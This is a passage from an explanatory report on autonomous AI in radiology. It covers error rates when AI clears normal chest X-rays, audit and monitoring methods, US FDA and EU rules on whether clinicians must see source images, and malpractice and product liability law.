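Vara attributes the certification mainly to its monitoring system, ATMON, rather than to the AI model. ATMON sets the threshold at each site and tracks the mammography machines, the rate at which the site finds cancer and the rate at which it calls women back for more tests. When a monitored value leaves its permitted range, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. Vara compares this to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots. However, a program that cuts its radiologists because the AI does half of the reading may not have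 enough left to resume full reading at short notice.

There is little direct evidence for this mode. Vara's main study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women in Germany and found more cancers with AI support than with standard double reading. But radiologists still did the reading, and Constantin points out that PRAIM tested a different mode from the one Vara has now certified. Vara also funded the study, according to MedTech Dive. The company's announcement doesn't include the share of exams it expects to clear or the number of cancers it expects to miss. Vara says that programs "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow", so results from routine use will probably take some time.

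### How many scans leave the queue, and how many are abnormal

The numbers are much better for chest X-rays. All these programs score each X-ray and clear those on the safe side of a threshold. A stricter threshold clears fewer X-rays overall but also clears fewer abnormal ones by mistake.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial tool on the X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal. The tool correctly classified 120 X-rays as normal, or 7.8% of the total, which is the figure usually quoted. It also classified 10 abnormal X-rays as normal, including one that was critically abnormal, so no radiologist would have viewed 130 of the X-rays (8.5%) if the tool had been used on its own.

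In the same study, the radiologists' original reports missed 28% of the abnormal X-rays and the AI missed less than 1%, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the two had different tasks. The AI only had to avoid clearing an abnormal X-ray, and it sent 1,399 of the 1,529 X-rays to a radiologist. A program that sent all of them would have missed nothing. It is more useful to compare the two on the 10 abnormal X-rays that the AI cleared. Radiologists would have caught about 7 of these at their average rate, and probably fewer, since an abnormal X-ray that the AI classifies as normal is likely to be a subtle case.

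*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp and colleagues, 2024), a study in the Netherlands, tested two thresholds on the same 1,670 X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies, including those from Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and India in the table below. For most of them, the reviewers calculated the counts from published accuracy figures. The Moscow row comes from a 2025 study by many of the same researchers.

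| Patients | Scans leaving the queue | Abnormal scans among them | Share of all abnormal scans missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 130 of 1,529 (8.5%) | 10 (1 in 13) | 0.9% |
| Dutch hospitals, cautious threshold | 314 of 1,670 (18.8%) | 60 (1 in 5) | 5% |
| Dutch hospitals, default threshold | 753 of 1,670 (45.1%) | 311 (2 in 5) | 26% |
| Singapore hospital | 5,989 of 20,944 (28.6%) | 299 (1 in 20) | 2.4% |
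| Moscow checkups | about 315,000 of 575,549 (54.8%) | about 290 (1 in 1,100) | Unknown |
| UAE visa screening | 936,252 of 1,309,443 (71.5%) | 749 (1 in 1,250) | 3.8% |
| Indian general population | 1,010,825 of 1,012,851 (99.8%) | 1,011 (1 in 1,000) | 33% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because each study defined "abnormal" differently. The Dutch count includes any abnormality, however minor, while the Moscow count includes only clinically significant discrepancies. Still, the difference between hospitals and screening is too large to be explained by definitions alone. Few people who come for screening are ill, so few of the X-rays that the AI clears can be abnormal.

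When few X-rays are abnormal, a poor system can also look safe. The Indian software was wrong about only 1 in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared, much like the Moscow systems, yet it missed a third of the abnormal ones. A program that cleared every X-ray in that collection would have been wrong about only 3 in 1,000. Buyers need both the error rate among cleared X-rays and the share of abnormal X-rays missed, shown in the last two columns, and sellers can easily quote only the more flattering figure.

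*Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* (Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues, 2025) is the most important recent study because it was prospective and very large. The Moscow study used three AI products, all set to miss as little as possible, and found clinically significant discrepancies in 0.05% of exams. But the later review counts an exam as truly abnormal whenever the AI did not clear it. This is implausible for all of the roughly 260,000 such exams and leaves the real number of abnormal exams unknown. Seven of the eleven researchers work for the Moscow health department's own center for this technology. The team nevertheless said that Russia's rules would have to change before the AI could legitimately work alone.

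### The case for not looking

Suppose 1 in 1,000 cleared X-rays is abnormal, roughly the rate in the screening studies, and the two invented readers from the earlier example check them. For every 1,000 cleared X-rays, the occasional reader would have a 30% chance of catching the one error and would wrongly dispute about 12 correct reports. The practiced reader would have an 80% chance of catching it and would wrongly dispute about 5. At the Danish rate of 1 in 13, the occasional reader would catch about 23 errors and wrongly dispute 11 reports, so viewing the images would be worthwhile, although most of those errors would not be critical. The argument for leaving images unviewed is therefore much stronger at a checkup clinic than on a hospital ward, even with the same software.

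Requiring a doctor to view every image may also mean that some are viewed too late. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, put the British shortage of radiologists at 30% and estimate that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. If AI reported the normal X-rays, radiologists would get to patients with tumors sooner.

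Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argue more generally that having a doctor and an AI read the same image often combines the weaknesses of both. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. The Cologne and Aachen experiments fit this argument well, because readers followed bad advice in one and overruled good advice in the other.

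They propose three ways to divide the work between AI and radiologists. In the first, the AI starts, for example by summarizing the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist interprets the images and the AI writes the report. In the third, cases go to the AI, a radiologist or both, depending on difficulty, and the AI could clear normal exams by itself. Only the third leaves images that no doctor views. Rajpurkar also says that complete automation isn't optimal on current evidence, and the two want pilot programs and perhaps an independent body to certify the systems. Dividing the work doesn't entirely remove the trust problem, because someone has to decide which cases are easy, and if the AI does that, nobody checks its decision.

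### Checking a sample

When radiologists stop reading the X-rays that AI has cleared as normal, hospitals can no longer find mistakes in the usual way, by comparing one doctor's reading with another's. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays. They don't think hospitals can rely on staff to report harm, because staff report so little of it.

Rereading a sample of the scans an AI has cleared can reveal a rise in its miss rate, but slowly. Suppose a clinic's AI clears 55,000 X-rays a year, 55 of them abnormal, and a radiologist rereads 5% of the cleared scans. The radiologist will see about 3 of the 55 abnormal ones. If a new X-ray machine then triples the AI's miss rate, the audit should find about 2 missed cases in the first three months instead of the usual 0 or 1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An auditor has to reread roughly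 3,000 cleared scans and find no missed cases to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. That figure assumes the auditor never misses an abnormality, and the Danish radiologists missed many.

A clinic could notice a sudden software fault much faster by running a set of old X-rays with known abnormalities through the system every week, though that wouldn't reveal a problem with the new machine. ATMON should help with that because it monitors the equipment directly. Its cancer detection signal has the same problem as the audit, because cancers are so rare that a site that usually finds 12 a month could find 8 by chance. A cancer that the AI missed may not be found until the woman feels a lump or returns for her next screening.

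Another option is to have a second AI read the image. *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results* (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the Moscow data. The second AI would catch only the mistakes that the two systems don't share, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that it could miss many.

### Objections and replies

In 2020 the American College of Radiology and RSNA asked the FDA to hold off on creating a route to market for autonomous AI in radiology. In a letter quoted in Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they argued that scanners and scanning methods vary too much between hospitals, that nobody had a defined way to make sure the software kept working, and that it couldn't use context or notice secondary findings as a doctor does. They wanted the FDA to wait until the AI tools it had already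 cleared were more widely used and had proved safe and effective under supervision.

Developers have since answered part of this. LumineticsCore avoids the variation by accepting one camera, ChestLink starts with the hospital's own archive, and ATMON is an attempt at the missing long-term monitoring. The point about context still stands. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. A radiologist who read the request would probably say so. An automatic report of "no abnormality" could be perfectly accurate and still reassure the wrong person. (The letter did welcome one kind of autonomous software, which would look for conditions such as osteoporosis on scans taken for another reason and alert the patient's doctors. That adds a reader instead of removing one.)

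At RSNA's 2025 meeting, Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that doctors no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis, so interpreting them no longer takes a medical degree and AI can do it alone. Warren Gefter, also from Penn, replied that current models aren't accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough. In an informal poll, 68.4% agreed with Gefter, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. Jha's premise may be fair for a driver's checkup, but it is hard to accept for an emergency patient with a pneumothorax.

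The same article quotes Hong, the Stanford radiologist, who had compared four report-writing models and found that 28% to 67% of their reports were acceptable, while 5% to 55% contained hallucinations. Hong concluded that autonomy requires "zero hallucination". These figures are a strong reason not to let such models sign full reports. They are much weaker evidence against ChestLink, which signs only one kind of report and can't invent a finding in it. People don't meet a standard of zero either, since the reviewers in the MAIRA-X study found sentence errors in 11% of the radiologists' reports.

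Newer report-writing models do better. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) summarizes a study in which 88.4% of AI reports were acceptable by the usual criterion, a rate similar to that of radiologists' reports. Most of the chest radiologists surveyed still did not consider the AI reports reliable enough to replace human ones. In a comparison done after the Danish study of normal X-rays, radiologists generally outperformed AI at identifying lung diseases. Plesner, who led the Danish study, then said in RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* that AI can identify normal X-rays but "should not be autonomous for making diagnoses".

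Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays will lose their sense of what normal looks like, tire faster and train less well. They suggest returning some normal X-rays to the radiologists' workload. This would save less time, but the same X-rays could serve as the audit sample.

Patients may also object. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI. British law currently requires a human to sign the report, so ChestLink couldn't work alone in Britain.

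### Whether to keep images that nobody views

Hospitals and clinics still need the source images with all of these systems. Doctors no longer routinely look at each image, but almost all the checks that replace this step rely on archived images. Oxipit's test at a new hospital uses old X-rays, and so does any later audit. If a clinic discovers in June that the software has been missing pneumothoraces since March, it can find the affected patients only by having someone reread three months of cleared X-rays.

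The image is also needed when a clinician questions the AI's reading. Nash and colleagues propose a workflow in which the treating clinician can ask a radiologist to read any X-ray the AI has cleared, the report states that AI wrote it, and patients can opt out. Clinicians are most likely to ask for this review when a patient is breathless but the report is "normal." The request should take one click, and ideally the clinician could open the X-ray while waiting for the answer.

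The third reason to keep the images is that they help in interpreting later scans. Vara's software analyzes up to three earlier rounds of a woman's mammograms, so deleting the ones it cleared would make its next reading worse. If a cancer appears two years later, the radiologist will want to know whether something was already visible in the same place, because doctors and whoever runs the AI need to respond differently to a missed tumor than to a fast-growing one.

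For these purposes, the archive should hold the original files at full quality, not compressed previews, along with the software version, the threshold and the result of the quality check. Otherwise an auditor could see that the AI had cleared an abnormal X-ray but could not tell whether the current version would do it again. Hospitals already store X-rays and mammograms, so most of this adds little work. Eye photographs from a family practice are more likely to be a problem because the practice may have no image archive. If the only copy is on the manufacturer's server, the practice should settle who can retrieve it, and for how long, before it tests the first patient.

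## What regulators require doctors to be able to review

A hospital can store every image without giving access to the doctor who acts on an AI interpretation. Neither US nor EU law appears to contain a general rule that image-reading AI must show its user the source images. The closest US provision covers software that lets a professional review the basis for its advice, but not software that analyzes images. EU law will require human oversight of medical AI from August 2028, but the requirement does not mention images.

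Statutes and regulations are binding, but FDA guidance and standards from professional colleges are not. A company that departs from FDA guidance still risks a dispute with the FDA, which enforces the law.

### The independent-review condition

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA authority over medical devices, which can include software for diagnosing or treating disease. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One of them, in section 520(o)(1)(E), is clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide what to do for a patient. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet to escape device regulation:

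- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives them recommendations.
- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

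These conditions come from the statute, but the FDA's explanation of them is nonbinding and much easier to change. The agency revised it on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA did not seek public comment on the revision, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

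The FDA describes the "basis" of a recommendation as the information that went into it, the method that produced it and the evidence that the method works. The software or its labeling should identify the inputs and describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including on which patients. The software should also alert the professional to missing or corrupted data about the individual patient. In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests a list of treatments for kidney failure that a doctor with enough time could work out by hand. The doctor can see which practice guidelines the program used, how the patient's data matched the guidelines' criteria and whether anything expected was missing from the record.

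The FDA also recommends that the intended user be able to understand the inputs independently. If that recommendation applied to image-reading AI, showing a family doctor an MRI scan might not meet it, because most family doctors can't interpret one.

The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the independent-review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review and urgency increases automation bias. An emergency doctor working from an unsigned draft report at night is in this position, even with the X-ray open.

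In another of the FDA's examples, a program reads a patient's record, including the radiologist's report on her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The FDA says the program fails the independent-review condition because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it takes from the record, what kinds of patients were in its data, or which variables most influenced its recommendations. The FDA does not object that the doctor can't see the mammogram, so when software works from a radiologist's report, the basis for its recommendations seems to include the report but not the images.

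### Image-reading AI remains a device

The FDA considers software to be analyzing an image if it measures a structure, identifies it as abnormal or locates a suspected nodule. In the guidance, "medical image" covers pathology slides, photographs of skin, and pictures not taken for a medical purpose if software analyzes them for one. Every diagnostic AI system that interprets scans or retinal photographs therefore falls outside the exemption.

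Giving the doctor the image doesn't change this. One of the FDA's examples is a program that examines an abnormality in an image and lists possible diagnoses in order of priority. The FDA tells readers to assume that each example meets every condition except those the guidance says it fails, and this one fails only the conditions about images and medical information. The doctor is therefore assumed to be able to independently review the basis for the list, but the program is still a device. None of the guidance's 32 examples of regulated software is classified based on whether the user can see the image. A company doesn't gain an exemption by showing the source images, and the condition about independent review doesn't forbid withholding them.

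What the user has to see depends instead on the product's authorized use, the purpose for which the FDA allows the company to sell it. The wording varies with the type of product:

| Type | Wording | Who has to look at the image |
|---|---|---|
| Triage: Aidoc's CT tool | The preview is "for informational purposes only" | The clinician who gets the alert, and the radiologist as usual |
| Detection: the federal definition for the whole class | "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist" | The clinician interpreting the scan |
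| Autonomous: LumineticsCore | "to automatically detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy" | Nobody |

The binding regulation that defines detection software is the closest US law comes to requiring image access. As FindLaw reproduces it, such software directs clinicians' attention to parts of an image "during interpretation of patient radiology images by the clinicians". The software can't do this unless someone has the images open, so a company selling a detection product that delivered only text would probably need a different kind of authorization. However, the definition concerns whoever interprets the scan, and it doesn't entitle an emergency doctor to see the image after a radiologist has read it.

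Narrower tools have similar limits. Overjet Dental Assist measures bone levels around the teeth on dental X-rays. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, dentists and hygienists can review the X-rays and correct the software's marks, but they should not use the software as the only means "to make or confirm a diagnosis".

The use the FDA authorizes for a device mainly restricts the company that sells it. It generally doesn't stop a doctor from using a lawfully sold device in another way, so a hospital might forward a detection tool's findings to a ward without access to the images, even though the company couldn't market the tool for that purpose. The hospital's policy may then matter more than the FDA's wording.

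Draft-report software has no authorized use yet, since the leading products have only breakthrough designations. It is almost certainly a medical device, though. Aidoc, for example, says First Read analyzes chest X-rays, which is enough to make it one. It is unclear whether the FDA's authorization will require the doctor who signs the report to have the full study, including earlier scans.

The FDA's advance review could also become lighter. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a request to exempt radiology AI tools from premarket notification, the FDA's usual review of such products before sale. Exempt products would still be devices, but the FDA would no longer check beforehand whether a company's instructions and screens gave users the information that users of that class of product are expected to have.

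### Whether text-only delivery could pass as text handling

A company might argue that its product only delivers report text, and that text isn't a medical image. The answer depends on what the software does to produce the text:

| What the software does | Likely status under the FDA's guidance |
|---|---|
| Analyzes an X-ray and outputs only text | Device |
| Summarizes a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
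| Summarizes the output of a legally sold image-reading AI | Possibly exempt, if the hospital uses that AI as its labeling describes |
| Uses a radiologist's findings to decide whether a stroke patient needs a transfer | Device, because the decision is urgent |
| Transfers or displays an AI's text unchanged | Generally not a device |

The argument fails for software that analyzes the X-ray itself. The FDA's test concerns the software's input, so leaving the image out of the output makes no difference.

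Since January, the FDA has given more freedom to software that starts from a radiologist's own findings. The software can propose a summary for the report and even a specific diagnosis based on guidelines, provided that a health professional reviews, revises and finalizes the text. The FDA says this does not apply if the software also analyzes the image to generate the findings or make measurements. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who says the FDA would have regulated such software under its previous guidance because it produces a specific diagnostic recommendation. Lotter thinks the change "opens the door for many LLM [large language model] use cases", but warns that a professional might not catch a wrong recommendation. Because the change is a decision not to enforce, the FDA could reverse it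 without a change in the statute.

A company could instead use one program to analyze the X-ray and list its findings, and a separate language model to turn the list into a report. The guidance is more lenient toward the language model, because it treats a summary of the output of legally marketed detection software, such as "twelve CAD annotations are present", as medical information and not as an image. But the program that analyzes the X-ray is still a device and needs its own authorization. The FDA also generally accepts a device's results as medical information only when they are used in line with the device's labeling. If that labeling assumes a clinician is interpreting the images, a company that sends the results to someone without the images has a weak case for calling them medical information. Selling both programs as one product wouldn't help either, because the FDA has a separate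 policy for assessing the regulated part of a mixed product.

The rules are loosest for software that delivers AI interpretations to doctors. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) reproduces two other exemptions from the same statute, one for electronic patient records under certain conditions and one for software that transfers, stores or displays device results and professionals' findings. Neither covers software that interprets data, and the exemption for patient records specifically rules out interpreting "medical image data". Being part of a health record therefore doesn't exempt an AI system from regulation. But a record system that only displays the AI's text appears to qualify for an exemption, and neither exemption requires the image to accompany the text.

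It therefore seems that no device rule is broken when a family doctor accidentally receives only the text of an AI interpretation, because the image-reading program is authorized and the record system doesn't need authorization. The FDA can bring this kind of exempt software back under regulation if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to cause serious harm to health, but it must first follow a set procedure.

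### The European rules and their new dates

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied in every member state since 2021. Software that provides information for diagnosis generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a member state has designated to assess devices. The manufacturer must state the product's intended purpose and explain its limits. The regulation does not generally require software to show the user the source image, and it can allow AI to clear normal scans without a radiologist, as the certificates for ChestLink and Vara's mammography software show. As in the United States, the intended purpose determines most of what the user sees.

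The AI Act, a separate EU law from 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include medical AI that needs a notified body's assessment. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for hospitals to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to provide instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use.

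Neither article applies to medical devices yet. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, changed that timetable because the technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing products were late. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, gives the new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices as 2 August 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) reported the same date in May, after negotiators reached agreement.

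Regardless of that date, hospitals that use AI have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Before the 2026 amendment softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Doctors may get some training in automation bias as a result, but the duty doesn't give them access to the images.

The oversight rules could also change before they take effect. The amendment lets the Commission limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including those on information and oversight, where product law already provides equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, according to the new paragraph as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The case for limiting the oversight article looks weak, since the Medical Device Regulation has no direct equivalent. The new paragraph does not cover Article 26, which requires hospitals to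 assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These limits were a compromise. The European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements entirely into the device rules, according to the industry association MedTech Europe, but the member states' governments insisted on parallel duties under both laws. Team-NB, which represents notified bodies, says that the AI Act's requirements therefore apply directly to medical devices, although one integrated assessment will cover both laws.

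The question may come up again. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed revising the device regulations and the AI Act's list of product laws, and MedTech Europe sees this as the next chance to change the outcome. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position on the reform.

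### Whether oversight requires sight of the image

Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" that output and stop the system if necessary, but the list of required abilities doesn't mention the input.

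On a narrow reading, the power to disregard the output is enough. The article covers all high-risk AI, including systems that sort job applications, so it's unsurprising that it has no rule about scans. It also says oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which implies that some systems can run with less supervision than others. If a doctor had to look at the image behind every output, Vara's autonomous triage would become unlawful in 2028, and nothing in the 2026 amendment suggests that lawmakers intended this.

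But the power to disregard an AI draft is of little use to a doctor who doesn't have the X-ray. If the draft omits a pneumothorax, the doctor has no reason to reject it. Training about automation bias might make the doctor distrust the draft, but it wouldn't reveal what was missing. It is hard to call this the effective oversight that Article 14 requires.

The more convincing interpretation is that someone in the process must be able to compare the AI's outputs with the images, but not necessarily the doctor who receives the result. For a draft report, the reading doctor fills this role and needs the full study before signing. Once a radiologist has read the scan and signed the report, the treating clinician isn't overseeing the AI and could act on the text alone without defeating the purpose of the article. When the AI reads scans autonomously, auditors who reread a sample of cleared scans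 can oversee it. But if an unsigned draft goes straight to a ward, the treating clinician is the only overseer, and a hospital that gave them only the text would struggle to defend the arrangement.

No court can have settled this for medical devices, because the article doesn't yet apply to them. The technical standards that caused the delay may settle much of it in practice, because following a standard is usually the easiest way for companies to show compliance.

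### Rules about sharing the images

Other laws govern whether a doctor can obtain images that already exist. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act also prohibits information blocking, which means unreasonably interfering with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, including images in a patient's medical record. If a hospital refuses to send a family doctor the CT scan behind a report, it may be breaking the law unless it has a recognized reason, such as privacy or technical infeasibility. Hospitals can face lower Medicare payments for violations, and developers of certified record software can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Patients also have a right under US privacy law to copies of their X-rays, which they can take to any doctor.

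The prohibition stops a hospital from obstructing access to the images, but doesn't require it to attach them to each report. It covers only healthcare providers, information exchanges and developers of certified record software, so a company that sells only image-reading AI is probably not covered. In that case, the duty rests with the hospital that bought the product.

The technical rules also favor text over images. The national minimum set of data that certified record systems must be able to exchange has long included imaging reports but not the images. In 2024, the US health department proposed requiring these systems to support links to diagnostic-quality images, but it does not seem to have finalized the proposal. Such a link would help a family doctor more than a right to request the scan, since few doctors will request one just because a report seems odd.

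The EU has gone further with its European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, which makes medical images and their reports a priority category that health professionals should be able to access across borders. This part applies only from March 2031, more than two years after the AI Act's oversight rules take effect. Between those dates, a hospital may have to show that its staff can oversee an AI system while a clinic in another country still can't open the scans.

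Britain's radiation safety regulations require employers to make sure that someone records a clinical evaluation of every X-ray and CT scan. The evaluator does not have to be a radiologist. For example, if a hospital leaves some limb X-rays to its orthopedic surgeons, a trained surgeon can record the evaluation. That surgeon legally needs the images, but a colleague who only reads the result does not.

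### Professional standards

Professional bodies have written guidance mainly for doctors who interpret scans. Under the American College of Radiology's guidance on communicating results, the final written report is the definitive record of an exam, and radiologists should compare a scan with earlier ones when they can, which they couldn't do with only a draft report. The college's technical standard for electronic imaging calls for brighter screens for diagnosis than for other viewing. This implies that other clinicians will look at images too, but on equipment that isn't good enough for every finding.

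The UK's Royal College of Radiologists makes a similar assumption. Its 2021 guidance on AI in reporting is about fitting the results into the systems radiologists already use to view and report scans. An AI interpretation emailed on its own would not fit that model.

None of this guidance is binding. The American college states that its documents are not inflexible rules and are not meant to establish a legal standard of care. The guidance also gives treating clinicians little help, because both colleges set standards for radiologists and have no authority over what a hospital shows its emergency doctors. A hospital that wants those doctors to see the source images before acting on an unsigned draft must write that rule itself.

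## How image access changes who is liable

When a wrong AI interpretation harms a patient, a court usually decides who pays, in a negligence claim against a doctor or hospital or a product liability claim against the software company. Device rules and professional standards don't settle the question. Access to the image can help a doctor who looked at it show diligence, but it can also help the patient's lawyer if the doctor could have opened the image and didn't.

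No published court decision appears to deal with a doctor who relied on an AI interpretation without seeing the scan, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about human colleagues and other kinds of software. Most of the law below is American, with some English cases that fit the problem closely.

### What a patient has to prove

Suppose a family doctor orders a chest X-ray for a 62-year-old smoker with a cough and weight loss. The AI interpretation reports clear lungs, but the X-ray shows a small cancer partly hidden by the collarbone. No one finds the cancer until 14 months later, when it has already spread.

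To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused harm by doing so. The family doctor and a radiologist who signs the report each clearly owe a duty. Whether the company does is less clear. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from an insurance provider for nurses, lists as an open question whether developers have a duty to patients when a human makes the final decision.

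A breach means falling below the standard of care, which depends largely on what other doctors in the same field do. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine*, an analysis of US law, says doctors must apply that standard independently, whatever the algorithm's output. There is little case law on AI, but the paper cites several older lines of cases that support this conclusion. Courts have allowed claims against professionals who relied on an intake form that didn't ask for a full history, and many have been unwilling to accept a technician's or manufacturer's mistake as an excuse for malpractice.

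Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may also come to include AI, in which case a doctor could be negligent for not using it.

To prove causation, the patient must show that proper care would have revealed the cancer and that finding it earlier would have made a difference. The archived X-ray helps with the first, because an expert can point to the tumor even though nobody can explain how the software reached its answer. The second is often harder to prove. If an early diagnosis would have given the patient a 40% chance of survival, the claim fails under the traditional rule because the patient would probably have died anyway.

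Courts disagree about whether to compensate a patient for a reduced chance of a good outcome when that chance was already below half. In *Herskovits v. Group Health*, a 1983 case about a late diagnosis of lung cancer, the delay had cut the patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. The Washington Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the delay had cut an English patient's chance from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords rejected the claim. A patient with a missed nodule can therefore receive a large sum or nothing depending on the jurisdiction, whether or not the doctors could see the images.

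### Claims against the company, and who pays in the end

A product liability claim concerns the product rather than anyone's medical judgment. The patient argues that the software was defectively designed, that the company failed to warn about a risk, or that the product was manufactured incorrectly. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* describes US law on medical software as unsettled. Courts have been reluctant to treat software like a physical product, and their decisions conflict. One court dismissed a claim against the maker of a surgical robot because the patient couldn't show how its error messages and failure had caused his injuries. Another upheld a jury's award against a developer whose software made a catheter keep burning heart tissue.

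In many states, the patient also has to show that a workable alternative design existed. NSO lists this requirement among the main obstacles for plaintiffs, and it is a serious one if the complaint is that the neural network should have been better. But the requirement should be much easier to meet if the complaint is that the product delivered only text, because the alternative is the same product with a link to the X-ray. The patient would still need to prove that a doctor with the link would have found the cancer.

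NSO raises another difficulty about causation. If doctors generally do better with AI than without it, the company can argue that the patient might well have suffered the same harm without its product.

In 2023, the Supreme Court of Alabama decided *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, the best-known US case about a doctor acting on a software report. The case involved heart screening, not image-reading AI. Clinics licensed the HeartWise program, and their staff performed tests and entered the results. The software generated a report, and a physician used medical judgment to decide on treatment, according to the opinion on FindLaw. A man who had been screened died, and his widow sued the clinic, two doctors and the developer.

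Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the developer, HeartWise, escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. But the court rejected the negligence claims against HeartWise "for multiple reasons", according to Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*. It dealt separately with a fraud claim, where it mattered whether the patient had relied on HeartWise's statements about its program. A company whose contract leaves decisions to the doctor may therefore still be liable if it tells the public that its software finds disease.

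Contracts can also move the cost between defendants through an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover another's legal losses. Such a clause can leave a hospital paying for a software company's mistake, or the reverse, though it doesn't stop the patient from suing either one. The outcome depends on bargaining power, which a small clinic seldom has. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece about clinical software in general, accuses vendors of an "assume nothing, disclaim everything" approach that puts the clinician's license at risk when the model is wrong.

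### Relying on a colleague and relying on software

Treating clinicians act on radiologists' reports every day, and courts usually accept this as reasonable. An English case from the 1980s, *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, shows how far a colleague's check can protect a doctor who has the image. A junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery. An X-ray showed the mistake, but the junior did not recognize it and asked a senior registrar to check. The registrar missed it too, and the baby received too much oxygen. The Court of Appeal held that the junior had done enough by asking, while the registrar had been negligent. (The House of Lords later ordered a retrial because the oxygen was only one of several possible causes of the baby's near-blindness.)

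The same decision tied the standard of care to the post a doctor fills, so inexperience is no defense. Specialists who interpret their own images are therefore held to the standard of a doctor whose job is to read them. If a hospital leaves wrist X-rays to its orthopedic surgeons, for example, a surgeon can't defend a claim by arguing that a radiologist would have seen more.

A clinician who relies on a report can still be liable for failing to act on it. In *Alexander v. Scheid* (Indiana Supreme Court, 2000), an orthopedic surgeon ordered a chest X-ray before a hip operation. The radiologist's report described a density in the lung, but nobody followed it up, and the patient turned out to have lung cancer. The court let her claim proceed. Access to the image made no difference because the report already described the density.

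The reasons for trusting a colleague probably do not carry over to an AI service. A radiologist has been examined by a licensing body, knows how to recognize an unusual case, and can be reached by phone. The radiologist also owes the patient a duty and normally carries insurance, so a patient whose family doctor reasonably relied on a negligent report can still sue the radiologist. For AI, FDA authorization partly substitutes for a license, but only for the uses it covers, and a draft-report product without authorization lacks even that partial substitute. If the company owes the patient no duty, excusing the doctor may leave the patient with no claim, which is a reason for courts to be less forgiving of doctors who rely on AI.

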